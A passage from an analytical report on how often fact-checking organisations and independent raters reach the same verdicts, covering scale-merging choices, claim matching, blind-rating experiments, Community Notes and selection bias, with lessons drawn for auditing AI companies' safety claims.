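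| Study | Organisations | Overlaps | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and The Washington Post | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | Five in Brazil | 142 | 97 (68%) |

Lelo thus interpreted nearly the same percentage in the opposite way to Lee's team. Lelo attributed the differences to the organisations' conflicting methods and to their interpretations of what the candidates had said. Lee's team also looked for reasons, but treated most of them as grounds for discounting the differences.

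The percentages are also less comparable than they look, because they include matches by chance. Lee and colleagues give no kappa, which would correct for this. In their data, 11% of PolitiFact's checks and 29% of Snopes' ended in "True" or "Mostly True", so two checks of unrelated claims would often both come out "False". If each organisation had rated 75% of the 749 claims "False", chance would produce at least 56% agreement, and a 70% match would give a kappa of at most about 0.3. The real kappa may be higher or lower. The team has put its data online, so somebody could calculate it.

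### Merging the steps of a scale

Lim reported in a 2017 draft that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Mantzarlis, writing for Poynter, went through the draft's tables and found no statement rated wholly true by one organisation and mostly or wholly false by the other.

The opposite verdicts came from the way Lim had merged the ratings. She placed both organisations' ratings on a five-step scale, then split it in two. "True", "Mostly True" and "Half True" went into the upper part, along with the Geppetto Checkmark, One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios, and all other ratings went into the lower part. A claim that PolitiFact rated "Mostly False" and the Post gave Two Pinocchios therefore counted as a complete contradiction, although the two ratings are adjacent on the original scale.

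Mantzarlis counted 15 pairs of opposite verdicts rather than 14. Four were of this kind, and in another three PolitiFact chose "Half True" and the Post chose Three Pinocchios. His objection is fair for those seven. The other eight pairs must have been at least two steps apart, which is harder to attribute to where Lim divided the scale.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, merged the ratings very differently, treating every degree of inaccuracy as the same. Her studies, published in 2015 and 2016, covered fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. With the ratings merged this way, she found much more consistency than Lim did. She told Poynter that she chose this method because her earlier work showed little correspondence between the scales, and One Pinocchio did not consistently mean "Mostly True". Agreement was weaker on graded ratings.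 Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between PolitiFact and FactCheck.org from her 2016 article. Any such comparison requires a researcher to first turn FactCheck.org's prose into a score.

Donald Trump's claim as president that "I've won awards on environmental protection" shows how the choice of coding can affect a comparison of verdicts. The Post gave the claim Four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it "Half True", because he had once won an award for giving away land in New York State after he ended up not building a golf course on it. The example comes from *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023). On Lim's five-step scale, where 1 is the most accurate, "Half True" is a 3 and Four Pinocchios is a 5. The table compares this pair with the milder one that Mantzarlis complained about.

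| Coding | "Half True" and Four Pinocchios | "Mostly False" and Two Pinocchios |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | Two steps apart | One step apart |
| Upper and lower part, as in Lim's draft | Opposite | Opposite |
| Accurate or inaccurate, as in Amazeen's studies | Agreement | Agreement |

Only the five-step coding distinguishes the serious disagreement from the minor one. PolitiFact told readers that Trump's claim was partly right, while the Post told them it was a whopper. Amazeen's coding counts those verdicts as agreement. Lim's two-part coding counts them as disagreement, but gives the same weight to the milder pair, two ratings that Holan thought could be equivalent. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the full table of paired ratings, so that readers can merge the steps as they like.

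Markowitz and colleagues kept the degrees of falsehood when they compared the two organisations' ratings of Trump's statements as president. Severity ratings for the 109 statements they could compare had a correlation of 0.45. Where the ratings differed, most were one category apart and six were two categories apart. The organisations agreed nearly perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire". Statements it rated "Half True" received an almost random spread of Pinocchios, which fits Lim's finding that most disagreement occurs in the middle of the scale.

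A correlation of 0.45 means that one organisation's ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. The figure probably understates how well the full scales correspond, because the Post's statements all had two to four Pinocchios, which left out the accurate statements and so the easiest distinctions. But correlation can also overstate agreement. If the Post had always been exactly one step harsher than PolitiFact, the correlation would have been perfect even though the organisations never agreed.

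Markowitz and colleagues conclude that when fact-checkers check the same statement, they are "remarkably consistent" about whether it is true or false. Their main comparison can support little of this conclusion, because they took statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse and looked for them in a database of only false and misleading statements, so every match counted as agreement that something was wrong.

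They ran three smaller tests that could have gone the other way:

- They searched the Post's database for the exact wording of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True", and found one.
- They took a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks and looked for the same statements elsewhere. Snopes had checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, with no disagreement about whether they were true.
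- All four researchers checked ten of the false statements themselves, without consulting any fact-checker's article. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one of the four thought the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false.

These results favour the fact-checkers, but the numbers are small, and a search for exact wording would miss a statement that the Post transcribed differently.

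### What counts as the same claim

Researchers who want more than a few dozen pairs need software to find them. Lee's team scored each pair of claims from 0 to 1 by the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and counted any score of 0.5 or above as a match. On Lim's hand-labelled data, about a quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed 31% of the real ones. The team chose the cut-off using the same data, so the error rate on Snopes' very different material could well be higher.

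In one of the mismatches, Snopes and PolitiFact gave opposite ratings without contradicting each other. Snopes rated "True" the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and PolitiFact rated "False" the claim that only one person died that day. The software matched the two claims because they share most of their words.

Lee and colleagues describe checking by hand the 228 pairs with different ratings, of which 57 (a quarter) did not involve the same claim. They describe no such check of the 521 pairs with identical ratings, where mismatches are just as possible, since two different false rumours about the same vaccine could easily share enough words to be paired. Dropping the 57 raises agreement from 70% to 75%. If a quarter of the agreeing pairs were also mismatches, dropping those too would bring the figure back to 70%. Removing mismatches only from the disagreements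 makes the organisations look more consistent than the evidence warrants.

The similarity cut-off greatly affects how many fact-checks count as matches. *Lost in translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) matched fact-checks across many languages and found that 32% had at least one counterpart at a cut-off of 0.8, but only 7% did at 0.9. A loose cut-off includes pairs like the two about the Capitol riot and makes fact-checkers look inconsistent, while a strict one keeps mostly claims with near-identical wording, which probably include many copied rumours that are easy to rate.

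Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, used the loosest definition of "the same claim", comparing whole subjects rather than single statements. They asked whether PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org gave readers consistent guidance on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions and the answers. According to Lee and colleagues, the three agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the debt, while only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. Amazeen's favourable result came from comparing fact-checks of particular advertisements. Both findings can be right, because organisations can agree about an advertisement and still give readers different pictures of the national debt.

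Two auditors could likewise reach different verdicts on an AI company's claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. One might test the consumer app in English and find the claim supported, while the other might test the version sold to programmers, in six languages, and find it unsupported. This disagreement would not be evidence that either auditor was careless. Their verdicts could be usefully compared only if both started from the same written claim, with the model version and test conditions fixed.

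FACTors is the largest collection of overlapping English-language checks so far. Altuncu and colleagues gathered 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations, all members of one or both of the international networks. They identified 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked, in 7,327 separate checks. To match claims, they chose a strict cut-off at which 95% of the matches in a hand-labelled sample were correct, but they did not check the final list by hand.

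The FACTors team also doesn't report how often the verdicts on those claims agreed, and no study from 2026 appears to have done so. Calculating this would take some work, because many of the organisations publish no fixed rating. The team trained a language model to sort the less standard verdicts into six categories, and it was right about 85% of the time in testing. If two organisations had reached the same verdict and the model labelled each independently with that accuracy, both labels would be right only about 72% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement would come from labelling errors. Anyone who attempts the calculation should check the original verdicts, at least for a sample. FACTors also can't be used to repeat Lim's comparison, because the Post's paywall kept its checks out of the collection.

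### From 228 different ratings to one contradiction

Lee's team sorted the 228 differences between Snopes and PolitiFact by cause:

| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes' more detailed set of ratings | 98 |
| Different focus | 59 |
| Similar claims with different key facts | 57 |
| Different timing | 13 |
| Contradiction | 1 |

The 98 pairs in the first row involve labels that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "Miscaptioned", "Scam" and "Satire". When Snopes calls a photograph "Miscaptioned", PolitiFact has to choose a rating such as "False", and few people would call that difference a disagreement.

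Another 13 differences between verdicts were due to timing. On 9 April 2021, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim "False" and mentioned that Snopes had found it unproven at the time. AI auditors would face the same problem if the company released more test records or updated the model between two audits.

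The 59 differences of focus are much harder to dismiss. In one, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. Lee and colleagues call this a subtle difference in focus, but the two organisations had the same facts and disagreed about whether a bigger office budget makes a claim about pay partly true. Editors have to answer questions like this when they choose a rating.

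The one remaining contradiction concerns a claim that Ben Carson, the former presidential candidate, had said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. In a 2014 column he had proposed deportation and loss of citizenship for "anyone caught involved in voter fraud". Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it "Mostly False".

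This, too, is a difference of interpretation, and another researcher could have classified it as a difference of focus and reported no contradictions. A stricter researcher could have counted all 59 differences of focus as contradictions and reported 60, or about 9% of the 692 pairs that remain after the 57 known mismatches are removed. The published figure of one in 749 depends heavily on how the researchers separated differences of focus from contradictions.

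The researchers assessed the differences after seeing the ratings. A student and the first author independently judged whether each of the 228 pairs really matched, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The student proposed reasons for the remaining 171 differences, the first author grouped the reasons into themes, and the whole team reviewed every case until they agreed. This was careful work, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed before discussion. The team also didn't start from a fixed list of acceptable reasons, and people who look for an explanation can find one for almost any two different ratings.

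The team also tried a mechanical test that doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the editors were focusing on. They merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", then counted the differences again. The number fell only from 228 to 193. Most of the remaining differences must come from mismatched claims, Snopes' special labels and ratings in the middle of the scale.

In an AI audit, the people explaining a disagreement may have a stake in the explanation. A company whose two auditors reach different verdicts will want to attribute the difference to scope or timing. The auditors may prefer that explanation too, because it means neither made a mistake. An audit standard could require the auditors to agree beforehand on which reasons can explain a disagreement, and to have someone who hasn't seen the verdicts decide whether the two tests addressed the same claim. It should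 also require them to report the raw count of disagreements alongside the adjusted one.

### Which claims two organisations check

Fact-checkers rarely check the same claim, and the claims they have in common are not a random sample. Lim found that about one statement in ten had been checked by both organisations in the study. For Snopes and PolitiFact, the share was about 6.5%.

The overlap was much larger for Trump's presidency, because the Post tried to record every false or misleading claim he made and listed 30,573. Markowitz and colleagues searched this database for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, but 116 of them (22.6%) were missing. To identify matches, two coders looked for a few identical words, the same topic and dates no more than three days apart. They agreed on 93% of the statements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80.

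The missing share was 35% for "Half True" statements and about 20% for the rest. The Post may never have looked at some of the missing statements. It may have examined others and considered them too mild for Two Pinocchios, which would make them disagreements about the rating. The database doesn't distinguish between these cases. The same difficulty arises when an AI auditor's report doesn't mention a risk, unless the auditor lists every test it ran, including those the model passed.

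Claims that two organisations both check are likely to be prominent, because PolitiFact looks for statements that people will repeat and Snopes follows its readers' interest. Agreement on these claims will be higher than on fact-checks in general if most are blatant hoaxes, and lower if most are ambiguous remarks by candidates. Lim's sample contained only candidates' statements, while Lee's included many viral rumours, so neither study's percentage can be applied to the thousands of claims that only one organisation checked.

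Fact-checkers also read each other's work, and the American Press Institute has noted that they are willing to link to and cite it even when they reach different conclusions. PolitiFact's article on DMX, for example, cited the one from Snopes. If the second organisation has read the first one's sources and reasoning, a matching verdict is weaker evidence than an independent one would be. Published articles rarely show how much the second checker relied on the first, so researchers can't correct for this influence afterwards. They can avoid it only by having people rate the same items separately.

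AI auditors will happen to check the same claim even less often than fact-checkers do, because a company that has paid for the annual audit Illinois requires has little reason to buy another. To learn whether two auditors would reach the same verdict, a regulator would have to order a second audit. It could limit the cost by having the second auditor check only a random sample of the claims in the first audit, and it should withhold the first auditor's report until the second auditor has finished.

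## Experiments in which several fact-checkers rate the same item independently

Published verdicts are a poor test of agreement, because fact-checkers choose different claims and can read each other's work. In an experiment, researchers avoid both problems by choosing the items and having every checker rate them on the same scale without seeing anyone else's answers. In the two main experiments, pairs of professionals chose the same verdict about 60% of the time.

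### Three fact-checkers and 207 articles

Facebook gave Allen and colleagues 796 links for their experiment, selected by software that prioritised articles that dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or were spreading widely. The team removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 of the rest at random. The resulting sample is closer to a fact-checker's real workload than examples picked by researchers, although the team could not inspect how Facebook's software selected the links.

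The three checkers were freelancers with more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking experience between them. They began with a trial of 20 articles, which each researched alone, spending up to 30 minutes on each article. The researchers then gave them feedback and had them discuss their larger disagreements. The checkers rated the other 187 articles with no contact between them. For each article they chose "True", "Misleading", "False" or "Not sure". They also answered seven questions on seven-point scales, such as how reliable the article was and whether the event it described had happened. The researchers averaged these answers into an accuracy score.

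| Verdicts of the three checkers | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 102 | 49.3% |
| Two the same | 87 | 42.0% |
| All different | 18 | 8.7% |

Fleiss' kappa for these verdicts is 0.38, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The fact-checkers' accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation was 0.69 for the 98 non-political articles and 0.56 for the 109 political ones, so politics made agreement harder but was far from the only cause of disagreement.

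The correlations between pairs of checkers ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 and averaged 0.62, so two of the three pairs must have been close to 0.53. Two checkers therefore rated the articles similarly, and the third often differed from both. The third checker may have been right, but a client who had hired only that person would have received noticeably different ratings.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When the checkers discussed the trial articles, the researchers found reasoned differences of opinion rather than misunderstandings or sloppy work. Four journalists who had just finished a prestigious mid-career fellowship also checked the same articles. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.67, only slightly higher than the freelancers'.

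### Three fact-checkers and Grok

Users of the social network X often ask its AI assistant, Grok, whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared answers from Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI tool, with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version, which covers 100 posts, the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's answers agreed with the professionals' ratings 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%.

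The researchers have since enlarged the sample to 188 posts, each rated by three hired professionals. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the professionals agree with one another 59.3% of the time and that Grok-3 agrees with a professional 57.9% of the time. Chance alone could account for the fall in agreement among professionals from 64.0%, because the earlier sample had only 100 posts. Grok's apparent improvement is harder to interpret because the two figures may not describe the same system. The February figure was for the bot that replies on X, and versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better than the bot even then.

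Grok's agreement with the professionals in the later figures is still below what a rater could achieve. If each post has one correct verdict out of three, and the professionals are equally accurate and make their errors independently, each would have to be right about 75% of the time for them to agree with one another 59.3% of the time. A rater who was always right would then match each professional on about 75% of posts, far more than Grok does. Agreement among humans is a useful benchmark for a model judge, but a model can match it while making as many mistakes as the humans.

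### How blind ratings compare with published verdicts

All three freelancers gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the 207 articles, but three people agree less often than two. When their verdicts are compared in pairs, with three pairs per article, 393 of the 621 pairs match. That rate of 63% is just below the 64% to 70% agreement between published verdicts.

| Comparison | Method | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
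| Professionals in the 188-post sample | Blind | 59% |
| Freelancers in the 207-article sample | Blind | 63% |
| PolitiFact and The Washington Post | Published | 64% |
| Five Brazilian organisations | Published | 68% |
| Snopes and PolitiFact | Published | 70% |

Blind agreement is thus lower by a few percentage points, not twenty. Correcting for chance makes the gap a little clearer. Lim's comparison of PolitiFact and the Post has a kappa of 0.47, against 0.38 for the freelancers, although the raw percentages are almost the same. The freelancers had fewer verdicts to choose from, so they would have matched by chance about 41% of the time, compared with about 31% in Lim's study.

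Nobody appears to have tested what causes the gap, but the studies' designs suggest some likely reasons. Facebook's software favoured doubtful articles, whereas published overlaps include many hoaxes that are easy to rate. An editor usually reviews a verdict before it is published, and at PolitiFact three do, so they can correct one reporter's unusual reading. Organisations also read each other's articles before publishing. The freelancers had none of this help, and each decided separately what an article's central claim was, so some of their disagreements may be verdicts on different claims.

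Giving everybody the same evidence might not have solved the problem. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked each of five medical claims against the same evidence, and agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. On three claims, all five experts found no relevant research. On the other two, five of the ten judgments were that no relevant research existed. Five claims are too few for a reliable estimate, but the experts disagreed about something as basic as whether a study is relevant to a claim.

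Better instructions do improve agreement on some questions. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated AI answers about the news, including the type of each source cited. Krippendorff's alpha for source type rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 after the team refined them. New specialists who had not helped write the guidelines then reached 0.83 on fresh material. They agreed less than the original group on whether an outlet was under state control, with an alpha of 0.69 against 0.93.

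Specialists with fact-checking experience also judged whether the AI's claims were true. This is harder to settle by written rules than whether a link leads to a newspaper, because raters must decide how much evidence is enough. Under the guidelines, raters reserved "false" for clear contradictions and marked ambiguous claims "true". An auditor who adopted that rule would resolve every ambiguous case in the developer's favor.

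### What pooling adds

The most encouraging result in the experiment by Allen and colleagues is that panels agreed with each other much more closely than individuals did. The average scores of the three freelancers correlated at 0.81 with those of the four journalists, while individual scores correlated at only 0.62 among the freelancers and 0.67 among the journalists. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's odd reading.

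A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates how much a panel gains. If the scores of individual raters have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate panels of k raters should have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.62, the formula gives 0.77 for panels of two, 0.83 for panels of three and 0.89 for panels of five. On political articles, where r was 0.56, it takes four raters to reach 0.83. Most of the benefit comes from the second and third raters. The formula assumes that two raters from different panels agree as much as two from the same panel. If that were true, the freelancers and journalists should have reached about 0.86, so the members of each panel probably shared some habits that the other panel lacked.

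The team also tested whether amateurs could replace the professionals. They recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each of them the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles. Half of the participants also saw each article's publisher. The participants did no research and took 36 seconds per article on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew crowds of different sizes from these ratings, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared each crowd's average rating with the three professionals' average.

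When the publisher was shown, the ratings of a crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, not significantly below the 0.62 correlation among the professionals themselves. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. This comparison favors the crowd, because an average of three professionals' ratings is less noisy than one professional's rating. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one professional and the average of the other two, which works out to about 0.69. The crowd of 22 came close to that, and ten amateur ratings cost only about $0.90 per article.

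The crowds struggled with the same articles as the professionals. In pairs of one article that most of the professionals had called true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 that saw the publisher scored the true one higher 86% of the time. The success rate was 90% to 92% where the professionals had been unanimous and 74% to 78% where they had disagreed. Individual amateurs were often wrong even when the crowd was right. Lay people probably could not judge a claim about training logs, but AI auditors could pool the ratings of several qualified people. The number of steps on the rating scale may matter less than the number of raters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that lay crowds matched expert verdicts about equally well on scales of three, six and roughly a hundred steps, with one exception for the longest scale.

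Pooling ratings can't remove an error that all the raters share. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked members of the public to rate news articles within two days of publication, and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching raised the probability of believing a false article by about six percentage points. In a second study, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching. The effect was concentrated among people who got low-quality search results, which are common when a false story is new and few reliable outlets have covered it. Auditors of a newly released AI model face a similar danger, because early coverage may mostly repeat the developer's announcement, leaving auditors who rely on it with only one source between them.

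Aslett and colleagues had six fact-checkers from leading national outlets rate each article at the same time as the public, and used the most common verdict to decide which articles were false. This was a sensible way to classify articles before any fact-check had appeared. But with three possible verdicts, an article would get the same label whether all six fact-checkers chose it or only three did.

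### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes programme uses a stricter rule than a majority vote. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post only if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026, *Fact-checking at a crossroads*).

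The software estimates each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

X's Community Notes algorithm estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. Raters who usually agree are placed close together. If a note appeals to only one side, the term for the match between the rater's and the note's positions accounts for most of its support, and the note's own helpfulness score stays low. X displays notes whose helpfulness score exceeds a threshold.

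Suppose that 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. In the larger camp, 95% of raters find the first note helpful, but only 15% of the smaller camp agree. The second note is rated helpful by 70% of each camp. In a simple vote, the first note wins by 79% to 70%. If the two camps count equally, the first note's score falls to 55% and the second note wins. The actual model makes further adjustments, but this is the main idea.

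A drawback of this rule is that most notes never appear. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Many of the posts were probably accurate, but X displayed a note on only 7.0% of those that Grok judged false. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered within about a minute.

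X also never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading.

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) examined about 2,250 posts about vaccines and had 382 people judge how hard each claim would be to check. The harder a claim seemed to check, the less likely it was to receive a public note. The researchers attribute this to volunteers avoiding the effort. They also cite a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which the rule suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes and a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could block notes on subjects of their choice.

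The 29 professional fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed also complained that the search for consensus delays or stops notes on polarising subjects, and that outsiders can't see who rates notes or by what standards. One called the programme "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participation is also falling. The news site Indicator reports an estimate that requests, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend.

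An AI auditor could use the same principle to identify findings that both a developer's supporters and its critics accept. These findings deserve extra weight, but agreement should not be a condition for publication, because either side could then block a finding by refusing to agree. If the raters remain divided over whether a model's safeguards work, the auditor should report both the finding and the disagreement.

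### Blind ratings in an AI audit

Suppose an auditor must judge a company's claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. At least three people should rate it, using the same written claim and test conditions. Each rater records a verdict and reasons before seeing anyone else's. The raters then discuss the claim, and the report gives both the first verdicts and the final one, for example "two supported, one not supported; after discussion, not supported".

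PolitiFact could adopt this order with almost no extra work by having its editors write down a rating before they meet. The editors would still have their full discussion, and PolitiFact would have a record of how often they disagree. Wilde and colleagues use a similar sequence, in which specialists rate alone and a senior expert settles the disagreements. But a reader who sees only the senior expert's answer can't tell whether the case was obvious or the specialists were split.

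The audit team also has to decide whether the raters should share their evidence. Giving them all the same file of test records is cheaper, and any disagreement will then be about how to interpret it, but they will all miss whatever the file leaves out. If each rater gathers evidence separately, as the freelancers did, the comparison covers their research as well as their judgement, but it costs several times as much. A reasonable compromise is to use a common file for most claims and have the raters research a few randomly chosen ones independently.

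## Evidence of bias in what is checked, who is judged and who pays

Even careful raters can mislead readers if the claims they check are unrepresentative, if the raters share a bias, or if their income depends on the verdict. Critics accuse fact-checkers of choosing claims to suit an agenda, judging one party more harshly and relying on money from social-media companies. AI auditors run similar risks. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in India.

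### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Nine American organisations checked the 2016 presidential and vice-presidential debates, but their choices of what to check overlapped very little. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) reports that of 880 sentences, presumably those that at least one organisation had checked, only one was checked by all nine. Seven organisations agreed on 12 sentences and four agreed on 97. Some differences were to be expected, because space and time were limited.

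The organisations' rules explain part of the difference. Snopes follows what its readers search for and ask about, and tries not to judge whether a claim is important. Full Fact picks subjects of national interest on which reference sources exist and its staff have expertise. FactCheck.org looks for factual statements that may be wrong and asks the speaker for evidence. If the evidence is good enough, it drops the claim without listing it on its website, so readers see the claims that speakers failed to support but not how many passed.

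Rules like these still leave many decisions to the individual journalist. During the vice-presidential debate, Mike Pence made several claims about budgets, taxes and unemployment in Indiana and Virginia. FactCheck.org examined some but not others that Allein and Moens consider comparable.

Fact-checkers choose doubtful claims to check, so their archives contain mostly falsehoods. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, collected 214,646 fact-checks that 236 organisations published in 51 languages between January 2019 and April 2024. They grouped 76.3% of the verdicts as "False", which included "Misleading" and "Mostly False", and 4.3% as "True", which included "Mostly True". The other 19.4% were verdicts such as "Half True" and "Missing Context".

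### Why the share of false verdicts is not a rate of lying

These percentages describe what fact-checkers chose to examine. They don't show how often people say false things, and they can't rank one speaker against another. Suppose three senators each make 1,000 checkable claims in a year, and the fact-checker's verdicts are always right:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 100 | 100 | 20 |
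| True claims made | 900 | 900 | 980 |
| False claims checked | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| True claims checked | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of checks with a false verdict | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Adams and Baker are equally truthful, but Baker's record looks far worse because the fact-checker looked at fewer of Baker's true claims. Clark says false things a fifth as often as Baker and has the same record. The general relationship is:

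false-to-true ratio among checked claims = false-to-true ratio among all claims × (share of false claims checked / share of true claims checked)

A fact-checker's archive shows the ratio of false to true verdicts, but not how much more likely fact-checkers were to pick a false claim than a true one. That also depends on how common false claims are in circulation. Guo and colleagues' collection has about 18 false verdicts for each true one. If half of all the clearly true or false claims in circulation were false, fact-checkers would have been about 18 times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one. If only a tenth were false, they would have been about 160 times as likely.

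A list of red-team failures has the same gap. Forty harmful answers might come from 200 attempts or from 40,000. Even if auditors knew the number of attempts, they could calculate only how often that team's attacks succeeded, because red-teamers use prompts they expect to work. To estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, an auditor has to draw requests at random from that use.

The same applies to a company's claim that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The auditor needs a random sample of such requests, from a source that both sides accept as typical. If the model failed on 1% of them, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A clean result on 300 requests is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do, so the auditor also needs the red team and should report the two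 results separately.

An auditor can also miss a failure by not measuring it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition software for years without comparing its errors across demographic groups. The institute therefore overlooked that the software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and African American people as it was to misidentify white men. The problem drew attention only after an outside audit, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades project.

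Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look. Complaints can be a useful guide; those about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, and an auditor who relied only on complaints about AI could neglect the same people. Adding random tests would reduce that risk.

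### Studies of political lean

Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, studied articles from 2018 to 2023 by three American and three Indian organisations. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list the politicians and parties in each article and mark whether the article helped, hurt or did not affect each one's image. The score for a politician is:

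score = (articles that help − articles that hurt) / all articles that mention the politician

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers treat zero as neutral. If 60 of 100 articles hurt a politician, 12 help and 28 do neither, the score is −0.48.

All six organisations had negative scores overall:

| Organisation | Country | Overall score | Score for an opposition leader |
|---|---|---|---|
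| PolitiFact | US | −0.10 | Trump, −0.48 |
| Check Your Fact | US | −0.12 | Trump, −0.48 |
| Snopes | US | −0.28 | Trump, −0.61 |
| Boom | India | −0.19 | Rahul Gandhi, −0.07 |
| OpIndia | India | −0.25 | Rahul Gandhi, −0.66 |
| Alt News | India | −0.28 | Rahul Gandhi, −0.28 |

The American organisations were also more negative about the Republican Party than about the Democrats, by a factor of about four at PolitiFact, six at Check Your Fact and seven at Snopes. Two experts checked a sample of GPT-3.5's labels and judged about 90% to be right, so faulty labels probably don't explain the pattern.

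Accurate fact-checks can produce unequal scores, because an article about a politician's false claim hurts that politician, while an article about a false rumour may help its target. Singh and colleagues expect a neutral organisation to praise and criticise politicians equally. That expectation would be right only if all politicians made false claims equally often and were equally often the targets of false rumours. They did not test whether any verdict was wrong.

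Comparisons of the same politician across organisations are more informative, because they hold the politician's own truthfulness constant. Check Your Fact belongs to The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, yet its score for Trump is the same as PolitiFact's, which counts against the simple explanation that left-leaning staff produce the negative scores. In India, by contrast, Gandhi's score ranges from −0.07 to −0.66 across three outlets. OpIndia, which has the lowest, was also about 34 times as negative about his Congress party as about the ruling BJP. The outlets' scores for the same man should not differ that much unless they choose different stories about him, write about him differently, or both.

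Altuncu and colleagues scored the political leaning of the 39 organisations in their FACTors collection. They used a language model trained for the task to label the full text of every article as left, centre or right, converted the labels to −1, 0 and 1, and averaged them for each organisation. More organisations leaned left than right, though a considerable number leaned right. They caution that the scores are not decisive and depend on the model's accuracy.

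Another problem with applying such a model to fact-checks is that they have to repeat the claims they examine, so an article debunking a right-wing rumour contains some of the rumour's language. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in different countries. The scores describe the wording of articles, so an organisation could write in a left-wing style and still rate every claim correctly.

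Altuncu and colleagues also cite a study of 313 fact-checks by the Spanish organisation Newtral. The study's researchers, who interviewed the fact-checkers too, found no systematic bias. They attributed the patterns they saw to journalistic decisions and flexible use of the verification rules. But that flexibility is itself a weakness, because it leaves room for bias that would be hard to detect.

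### The dispute over whether the method is sound

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers rate statements containing several facts as if they contained only one, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They attributed both practices to an unspoken assumption that facts are unambiguous and that politicians therefore can't genuinely disagree about them. This objection would apply even if every fact-checker were politically neutral.

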